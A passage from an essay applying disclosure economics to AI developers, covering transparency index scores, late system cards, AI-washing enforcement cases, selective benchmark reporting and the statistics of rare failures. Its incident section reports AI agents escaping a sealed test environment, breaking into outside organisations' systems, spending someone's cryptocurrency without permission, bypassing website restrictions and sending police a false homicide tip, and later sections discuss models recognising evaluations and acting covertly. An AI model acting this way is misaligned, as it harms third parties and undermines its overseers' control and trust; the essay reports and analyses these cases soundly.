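The first premise fits capability claims better than safety claims, which buyers often can't check even after using the product. Grossman thought sellers who can't prove quality could offer a warranty instead, and that buyers would distrust any seller who offered less than full cover. Larkfield could promise to pay for every clause Docket misses, but a warranty to customers does little about harm to people who aren't customers.

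The fourth premise is a strong assumption about buyers. Suppose half of them never think about what a website leaves out and assume that a silent company is average. If the price is midway between what the two groups would pay, companies that scored below 33 can stay silent.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. Similarly, if an AI developer runs forty benchmarks and announces six, a sensible reader assumes that the other thirty-four results are no better than the worst of the six.

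### When publishing is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the second premise. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out a simple version for students at Stanford University. Suppose publishing reduces a company's payoff by 10, in the same units as the score. A company exactly at the cut-off *T* gets *T* − 10 if it publishes and *T*/2, the average of the silent companies, if it doesn't. It does equally well either way, so *T* is 20.

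Companies that scored below 20 therefore stay silent, and buyers value each of them at 10. A company that scored 19 would keep only 9 after paying the publishing cost of 10, so it stays silent even though buyers then can't distinguish it from one that scored 1. No company would publish if the cost were 50 or more.

A common criticism of the model is that it sets the same publishing cost for every company. Bad safety results may well cost more to publish than good ones, because a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers. If the cost is 30 for scores below 50 and 10 for the rest, every company below 50 stays silent, including many whose results are mediocre but not scandalous.

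How much a disclosure hurts a company also depends on how rivals would react. Smith points out that companies have a reason to hide good news that would encourage competitors, such as strong demand, but not good news that would discourage them, such as a technical advance. This suggests that AI developers will publish high benchmark scores but keep quiet about how they achieved them.

### When nobody knows whether there is a result

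The risk of helping rivals can't explain every silence, because managers also withhold information that rivals couldn't use. Dye (1985) set out to explain this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, using a model in which investors don't know whether a company has information to disclose. A company that never ran a test usually can't prove that it didn't, so a company with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

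Let *u* be the chance, as outsiders see it, that a company never ran the test. A silent company is then either an untested one, worth 50 on average, or one hiding a score below *T*, worth *T*/2 on average. The cut-off is the value of *T* that equals the average of this mixture:

*T* = 100√*u* / (1 + √*u*)

| Chance that a company ran the test | Companies stay silent below | Silent with no result, per 100 companies | Silent and hiding a result, per 100 companies |
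|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 50 | 21 |
| 90% | 24.0 | 10 | 22 |
| 99% | 9.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When buyers think there is an even chance that a company ran the test, a company that scored 5 can stay silent and be valued as if it had scored 41. This hurts companies that really have no result, because buyers would otherwise value them at 50.

About as many companies are hiding a result at 90 percent as at 50 percent, because more companies have one to hide. But the companies hiding a result now make up two-thirds of the silent ones, up from less than a third, so buyers have much more reason to be suspicious.

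This model probably applies better to safety tests than to capability tests. Outsiders know that every leading developer runs the well-known benchmarks, but they seldom know which dangerous capabilities a developer tested for, or how many versions of each test it tried.

### Publishing the list of tests

A company can give up this way of hiding bad results by publishing which tests it has run, or by announcing them in advance. If Larkfield says in January that it will test Docket for accuracy, bias and privacy leaks, and in June publishes only the accuracy and bias results, customers know to ask about privacy leaks. Using another model, Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the more likely investors are to know whether a company has information, the worse its news must be before it stays silent.

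In the October 2025 system card for its model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic named a set of tests involving extreme misconduct but declined to give the full results. A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that the model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its behavior might not predict what it would do in reality. Outsiders can't verify that explanation without the transcripts, but because Anthropic disclosed the omission, they know that the results exist and can press for them.

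A rule that companies must publish every result could discourage them from testing. In the 50 percent case, buyers value an untested company at 41.4. If the company runs the test, it can publish a score above 41.4 and hide a lower one, which earns it 58.6 on average. If it had to disclose both the test and the score, it would average 50 whether or not it ran the test, so it would gain nothing by paying for one. Regulators or customers can avoid this problem by choosing the tests themselves and insisting that companies run them.

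Penalties for silence can also fail to increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must compensate buyers if they catch him withholding what he knew. When the damages or the chance of getting caught rise, the seller discloses less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something whose seller has kept quiet. The result may not apply to safety failures, whose victims are often not buyers and may never learn whom to sue.

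### What AI developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much developers publish about their main AI models. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information.

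The average score was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they shared nothing about their models' training data, risks or safeguards.

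Part of the drop since 2024 came from the researchers rewriting many indicators and adding several companies that publish little. But some companies they had scored before also lost points, including Mistral (37), Meta (29), OpenAI (14), Google (6), Anthropic (5) and Amazon (2). A few companies stopped publishing kinds of information they used to give. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

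Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. The risks of disclosure explain the first two better than Dye's model does, because nobody doubts that a developer knows what it trained on. Publishing these details could help rivals and give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

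Most developers publish many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. A model trained on the questions can score well without being very capable, so a benchmark score published without this information may be a half-truth.

The index publicizes missing answers, which should make silence more embarrassing. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that such companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers may ask more questions, as unraveling requires, or these companies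 may have fewer secrets that a leading rival would want.

The scores in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) measure how much a company publishes, not whether its model is safe or its statements are true. They also reflect effort, because companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The edition is becoming dated, since it covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released several newer ones.

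### Late and missing system cards

One indicator is whether a developer tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results when the model comes out. In 2025, several companies released models without publishing results at the time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental, and outside researchers complained that the card gave few details about safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to examine.

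None of this shows that the companies were hiding bad results. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no new risks, and a company in a hurry may finish its tests before it writes up the results. But a developer with alarming results could give the same explanations. Google decided which models counted as experimental and OpenAI decided which counted as frontier, so each company also decided when the public should expect a report. A late model card is better than none, but until it is published, people using the model have to rely on the developer's word.

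### The failures developers published in 2026

Developers also published a good deal of bad news about themselves in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company published six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems.

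By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page described 19 cases of misbehavior by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Forlini (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The latest four all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency without permission on June 26. OpenAI discovered this in September, so the owner couldn't have heard about it from the company for more than nine weeks. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed an October 6 incident within ten days.

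Anthropic started looking through its own records two days after OpenAI's July disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on July 24 and sent notices to the organizations on July 27. It had reached two of them by the time it published the report on July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

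That review missed some records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The records contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

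On October 9, Anthropic published a further group of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Among other things, its models had worked around restrictions on outside websites and submitted a form they should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency.

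On July 18, Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

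For the three break-ins Anthropic found in July, nearly all the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong, and it sent the notices three days after finding out. In Dye's model, companies either have a result or innocently lack one, but a developer can also lack a result because it never looked. Anthropic already had the relevant test records, but searched them only after learning from a rival's failure what to look for.

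### Why a company might volunteer bad news

Companies volunteer more bad news than they would if they cared only about what buyers will pay today. Smith cites research finding that the standard models can't explain how often managers forecast poor results. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candor, fear a lawsuit if they wait, or be considering how the news will affect the business later. AI developers have similar reasons, and some AI laws now require them to report serious incidents.

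A company may also publish because it expects the news to come out anyway. This seems a weak explanation for Anthropic's disclosure of the July break-ins, since the two organizations it reached hadn't known about them. But once Anthropic told them, either could have gone public, so publishing its own account first had an obvious advantage.

When one company discloses a bad result, outsiders become more suspicious of rivals that stay silent. After OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test, outsiders had reason to think that other developers' records contained something similar. In the test score example, if outsiders think it is 90 percent likely that a company has a score, rather than 50 percent, the cut-off for publishing falls from 41 to 24. A company that scored 30 would then publish instead of staying silent. Anthropic added to this pressure by urging other developers to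 do the same kind of review.

Disclosures of bad results can also include flattering comparisons. In its July report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and then listed ways its own incidents differed. For example, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic also noted that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real, but cautioned against concluding much from three cases. Investors may even take a model's escape from a sealed test as a sign of its capability.

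These motives don't make the reports false, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published details that could embarrass them. But each company chose which incidents to include and judged their severity itself. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but withholding the names makes it harder for outsiders to check the claim of "minimal real-world impact".

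The number of published incidents is a poor way to compare developers. A developer that has published none may never have searched, so OpenAI's 19 cases don't show that its record is worse. If customers and journalists punish whoever reports the most, publishing does a company more harm, and Verrecchia's model predicts that more companies will then stay silent. A fairer comparison would account for how many records each developer searched and how. Anthropic published both for its break-ins, which is how outsiders know that its first count was too low.

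## What the record of AI product claims shows

Anyone with the evidence can check a specific claim against the facts, but a court has little to examine when a company says nothing. Since 2024, US authorities have brought a series of cases accusing companies of exaggerating claims about their AI products. Most ended in settlements, in which the company accepts an order, usually without admitting wrongdoing. In the one criminal case below, the defendant has pleaded not guilty. These accounts therefore rest on what the authorities found or alleged, not on a verdict.

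| Company | Claim | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used client data to pick investments | Settled, March 2024 | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | Settled, March 2024 | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | Agreed to settle, September 2024 | $193,000 payment |
| Presto Automation | Its AI eliminated human order taking | Settled, January 2025 | No penalty |
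| Nate | Its AI completed online purchases | Founder charged, April 2025; denies it | More than $40 million raised |
| Workado | Its AI detector was 98 percent accurate | Settled, final August 2025 | No payment |
| Air AI | Buyers would earn large sums or get refunds | Agreed to settle, March 2026 | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
| Cox Media Group and two others | An AI service offered "Active Listening" | Settled, final August 2026 | $930,000 in total |

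The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, brought the first two cases against small investment advisers. The SEC (2024) found that from 2019 to 2023 Delphia had advertised AI it did not have, and that Global Predictions had falsely promised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia's chief executive, Andrew Peek, told clients that the SEC's press release was "a marketing stunt". The Logic reports that he later said he had not meant that the allegations were untrue. The SEC blamed general excitement about AI and described no particular pressure on either firm.

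### Products that relied on hidden workers

The record contains much more evidence of the pressure on Presto, which sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), most of Presto's revenue in 2021 came from tablets that diners used to pay at the table. Presto was about to go public by merging with a shell company listed on the stock exchange for that purpose, and it wanted investors to see it as an AI company in a fast-growing market. Investors put in $55.5 million when the merger closed in September 2022 and another $9.5 million the following May.

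Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on another company's AI, which Presto's filings called "our technology". Presto then introduced its own system and told investors in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. In fact, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order the first version handled. A later version still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders.

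Presto also reported that its product completed more than 95 percent of orders without intervention. It counted only intervention by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by someone in Manila counted as automated. Several executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one complained that the company was quoting this figure to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

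This is close to the situation Stein described, in which managers care most about investors' opinion when they are about to sell shares. But the SEC did not have to show that anyone intended to deceive, because negligence was enough for the violation it charged. It imposed no fine, after considering Presto's poor finances and cooperation. By then Nasdaq had delisted the shares.

Some investors had checked Presto. In December 2022 an asset manager warned the company to be more open about having only one commercial deployment and no patented technology, but the warning did not mention the human workers. An analyst who covered the shares learned how much of the work those workers did only when Presto disclosed it in November 2023.

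Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, was criminally charged over a similar arrangement. Nate said its app would let shoppers buy from any website with a single tap while AI filled in the forms. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the internal page that displayed the rate and told staff it was a trade secret.

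Saniger raised more than $40 million, and prosecutors say he repeated the claim during investors' checks. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty that December and that the court released him on a $250,000 bond.

Capability claims are usually easier to test than safety claims, but these two cases are exceptions. When the burger or the sneakers arrived, customers could tell that the product worked, but not whether software had done the work. Many customers wouldn't care, but investors had good reason to, because a company that needs more workers for every extra order will not earn the profits they expect from software. Investors would have learned more about this from the payroll than from a demonstration.

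### What the consumer cases add

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. The agency said DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Three other cases involved businesses that sold online shops by promising that AI would help make them profitable. The FTC alleged that two of them, Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine, had cost customers at least $25 million and more than $15.9 million, respectively. Courts had temporarily halted all three businesses by the time of the announcement. The fifth case, against Rytr, concerned a tool for writing fake reviews rather than an exaggerated capability.

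The shop cases are weak evidence of how investors affect AI companies. The sellers wanted money from customers, some of whom paid tens of thousands of dollars, and promises of easy income are much older than AI. DoNotPay is more relevant because its claim was about how well the software worked.

Workado's accuracy claim is even closer to Larkfield's 96 percent claim. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found it was right 53 percent of the time. Guessing between two options would be right about 50 percent of the time. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any such claim when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence.

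The sums that companies pay can be much smaller than the losses regulators allege. The FTC (2025) said that Air AI's customers, many of them small businesses, had lost as much as $250,000 each. The company and its owners later agreed to an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because they could not pay. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities.

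In the Cox Media Group case, the FTC (2026) said that three firms had deceived customers about a marketing service called Active Listening, whose name implied that it could pick up people's conversations. The case is unusual because many people would have found the service more alarming if it could do this.

### Why counts of cases differ

Lawyers disagree about how many cases the FTC has brought over AI claims. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, says the agency started more than a dozen cases associated with AI washing in 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three between April 2025 and February 2026 that alleged deceptive marketing claims about AI, including one against Growth Cave over its "AI software". The periods overlap only partly, but the counts probably differ mainly because they define an AI case differently. A broad definition includes a get-rich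 scheme that mentions AI in its advertisements, while a narrow one may not.

The same difficulty affects counts of securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over losses they blame on misleading statements. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks these suits with Stanford Law School, counted 7 related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Fleischaker reports several more in 2026 that alleged AI washing. Private plaintiffs have also sued Microsoft, Alphabet, CVS and other companies over AI that are much larger than those in the regulators' cases above.

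"Related to AI" is a wider category than AI washing. Shareholders could sue a chip maker that overstates how many orders it expects from data centers, or a software company that fails to warn that chatbots are taking its customers. One tracker might count these suits while another leaves them out. Totals also change if a tracker includes state courts, or counts several complaints about the same events separately. All these totals measure accusations, and lawyers are more likely to sue after a large fall in the share price, whether or not a false statement caused it.

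None of the companies in the regulators' cases above trains the most capable AI models. Frontier developers could be more honest about their products, or regulators could find it easier to prove that a call center in the Philippines exists than to prove that a benchmark result is misleading.

### Comparing what companies say with what they do

Enforcement finds only some of the companies that exaggerate, so researchers have also looked for AI washing across whole stock markets. They score each company on how much it talks about AI and how much it seems to invest in it, then look for companies that talk a lot but seem to invest little.

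Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied about 2,300 listed Chinese companies outside finance and information technology, covering 2018 to mid-2025. Their talk score counted 142 AI terms in reports and presentations, and rose further if an AI model judged that the accompanying pictures were decoration and not evidence. Their investment score combined patent quality, spending on software and data, and the share of pay that went to technical staff.

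The researchers flagged a company as AI washing in any quarter when its talk was in the top 30 percent of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. They flagged 12.4 percent of the 45,128 company-quarters they studied. The thresholds largely determine this figure, so it doesn't show that one company in eight was misleading investors. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15 percent of company-quarters (30 percent times 50 percent) would meet both conditions by chance. The actual figure is lower because the companies that talked most were somewhat more likely than others to invest.

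Wen and Guo compare their figure with 10.8 percent for US companies, from a 2025 study by Li. That comparison needs care because they describe Li's measure of investment differently in two papers. They say in one that it used hiring, but in the other, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026), that it used research spending and patents.

The second paper presents software that breaks a company's disclosures into individual claims and checks each against pictures, video, patents, job advertisements and spending. This is better than counting words, but one of the reported figures is questionable. To find likely cases, Wen and Guo first selected companies in the top quarter of their industry for AI talk and the bottom quarter for investment. They report that 21,847 of 88,412 company-quarters qualified, or 24.7 percent. The most that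 could qualify is 25 percent, so almost every company in the top quarter for AI talk would also have to be in the bottom quarter for investment. That is hard to reconcile with their other paper, where companies that talked more about AI tended to invest more.

### How investors and lenders responded

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* found that companies that talked more about AI than they had before did not go on to invest more. Among companies that found it hard to raise money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. Investors still rewarded the talk, at least briefly. A one-standard-deviation increase in the talk score was associated with market-adjusted share returns about 1.3 percentage points higher in the days around an earnings announcement.

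Over 180 days, that benefit was no longer detectable, and investment predicted higher returns instead. For the flagged companies, the same increase in talk went with returns about 7 percentage points lower. Frequent traders bought more shares in companies that talked more, while long-term institutions such as social security funds favored companies that invested and held less of the flagged ones. Wen and Guo attribute the institutions' choices to their visits to companies, but the shareholding regressions they report include no measure of visits.

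A serious weakness of the study is that it flags companies based on their investment in the four quarters after an announcement, which overlap with the 180 days over which it measures returns. Suppose a company announces an AI project in good faith, then loses its largest customer two months later. It cancels the project, its shares fall, and the study counts this as AI washing that investors punished. Nobody could have known on the day of the announcement that the company would be flagged. The early rise in the share price does not depend on the flag, so it is stronger evidence than the later fall.

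*Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines borrowing costs among Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2024. It defines AI washing as talking about AI more than a company's AI patents would predict. In 2021, China's new five-year plan made AI a national priority, which gave lenders more reason to find out which companies really had the technology. Borrowing costs for companies that had already been AI washing then rose by 12.5 to 19.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to those of other companies.

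On a loan of 100 million yuan, that is an extra 125,000 to 193,000 yuan a year. The average borrowing cost in the sample was only 1.69 percent, so the increase is noticeable but not severe. It mostly removed an advantage, because these companies had previously borrowed more cheaply than others, and after 2021 the difference shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and Li, which found that AI washing made it easier to get bank loans.

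### Does a gap prove deception?

Xu and colleagues argue that the gap between talk and patents reflects deliberate deception. Companies with a larger gap were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and more likely to break regulations later. Wen and Guo add that the companies they flagged had also talked unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse when those were fashionable, and showed no sign of building related businesses afterward. This is the strongest evidence of deception, because bad luck alone probably doesn't explain why a company would make the same kind of announcement in each boom and never follow through.

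Even so, these results describe groups of companies, and a single company might have a large gap for innocent reasons. A manufacturer that rents AI from a supplier can use it heavily without producing any patents. Companies also keep some inventions secret, and patents can take years to obtain. A company with ambitious plans may receive a subsidy because the plans are real. Later violations might show that a company is badly run without showing that its statements about AI were false.

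The method can also miss outright lies. If Larkfield had dozens of patents and a large research team, it would score well on investment, and its misleading 96 percent figure would not affect the result. The method could also flag a smaller competitor that mentioned its rented AI often but described it accurately. To prove a misstatement, someone has to identify a particular sentence and show that it was false, as the SEC did with Presto's filings. Such studies can help a regulator decide where to look first.

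### How an accurate test score can mislead

Some of the most important AI claims would easily pass these checks, because the companies making them invest heavily and publish real scores. A real score can still mislead if the company chose it from many.

Suppose Docket really catches 80 percent of risky clauses, and Larkfield tests it on 100 clauses at a time. Luck will move each score by about 4 points in either direction. If Larkfield runs the test ten times with fresh clauses and publishes the best result, it will report about 86 percent on average. With fifty runs, it will report about 89 percent. "86 percent in our tests" is a half-truth because Larkfield did get that score, but Docket hasn't improved. With 1,000 clauses per run, the best of ten would average only about 82 percent.

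The same thing happens when a company tests many versions of a model and reveals only the one that scored best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused large developers of benefiting from this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers often quote the ranking, and they could withhold the scores of versions they chose not to release. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

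The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30 percent. Such data can help a developer tune a model to what the site's users like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking and therefore an interest in the outcome.

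LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the study contained factual errors. It said it invited every developer to submit models for testing, so a developer that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favoritism, but it doesn't remove the advantage of choosing among many versions. Part of that advantage is luck, which fades if the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. The rest comes from finding the version that best suits the site's voters, and more votes won't correct for that. Publishing how many versions each developer tried would let readers judge the winning score.

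Companies can also advertise a score from a model that customers don't get, as Meta did with Llama 4. It advertised a second-place ranking for a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement called the tuned version experimental, but anyone who read only the headline score would have expected a much better model than the one they could download.

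Developers also choose which benchmarks to report and what counts as success. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60 percent of the time. In five independent tries, it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once and an 8 percent chance of succeeding every time. A company could accurately publish any of these three figures. The 99 percent figure is useful to a mathematician who can recognize a correct answer among five, while the 8 percent figure matters more to a hospital that needs the right answer every time.

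*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and slight variations of each question, the same five averaged 86 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Both results are accurate, but someone who saw only the first would expect about 3 failures in 100, compared with 14 under the stricter standard.

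### Bold claims that turned out to be true

Many AI claims in recent years sounded exaggerated but were correct. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI had arranged its own marking, so there was some reason for doubt. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for one of its models, whose answers the contest's organizers had marked. By late 2026, AI models had proved conjectures that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

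Anyone who dismissed every surprising announcement as AI washing would have badly underestimated how fast the technology was improving. These achievements were unusually easy to verify because the Olympiad problems were new, the organizers decided what counted as a solution, and mathematicians could read the proofs line by line. An investor considering Nate, by contrast, had only the founder's word for how the purchases were made.

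## Why safety progress is easier to overstate than capability

One correct proof shows that a model can solve a hard problem, but a thousand harmless answers don't show that it will never do harm. A developer that makes a safety claim has to give evidence that something won't happen. The case that safety progress is easier to overstate than capability rests on four premises:

1. Rare harms seldom show up in ordinary use.
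2. A clean test may mean that the model is safe or that the test is weak.
3. The developer chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing.
4. Much of the cost of a mistake falls on people who are not the developer's customers.

All four are open to serious objections, some of which succeed for certain kinds of harm.

### What 1,000 clean trials can show

Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 independent trials of Docket and sees no privacy leaks. If Docket leaks with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. At 95 percent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any leak rate up to about 3 in 1,000.

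The true rate may be zero, but the clean test can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000. If customers use Docket a million times a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 leaks a day.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
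| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Capability tests need far fewer trials. If Docket catches 80 percent of risky clauses, 1,000 trials are enough to measure that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. On the other hand, safety tests often consist entirely of dangerous requests, which are rare in practice. If only one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that receives a million requests a day and fails on 3 in 1,000 dangerous ones will fail about three times a day, not 3,000.

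Testing each request only once can also hide failures, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, freely downloadable models on 313 harmful requests. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. The largest commercial models may do much better, but testing each request only once could mislead their developers in the same way.

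Developers do not have to wait for rare failures, though. Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from it, and then corrected for how much less likely the original was to give the same answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

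These methods weaken the first premise for harms that someone has thought to test for. A large developer also sees far more use than any customer, so a failure that happens once in a million uses could appear in its records every day or two. Both methods work best with access to the model's internal calculations, which are private, as are the records. The developer can therefore learn about rare harms while its customers see nothing wrong.

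### A safe model or a weak test

Suppose half of all models have a dangerous flaw, and models without the flaw always pass a certain test. If the test catches nine in ten flawed models, only about 9 percent of the models that pass are flawed. If it catches one in ten, about 47 percent are, so passing is almost no evidence that a model lacks the flaw. The developer can announce "no dangerous behavior found" in either case.

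Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that some critics go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarks are close to useless. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts on which a model never fails. If someone initially thought that failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 were equally likely, this result reduces the probability of the worse rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent, which is strong evidence. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result reduces it only to about 44 percent. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

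A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts with no unsafe responses. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, so "we blocked 95 percent of attacks" means little unless we know how often those attacks succeed against other models.

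According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the most capable models also often recognize when they are being evaluated. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research on whether this affects behavior. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test.

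Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test has little effect on how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. However, it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognize the test. Capability tests are less affected, because recognizing a mathematics exam doesn't help a model solve the problems.

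### Who chooses the tests and the pass mark

Developers choose which capability and safety scores to publish. Customers and rivals can run other capability tests and compare the results, and they can do the same for some safety properties. But respectable safety tests give conflicting results, and nobody has settled what counts as safe enough.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents, and a different model came first on each.

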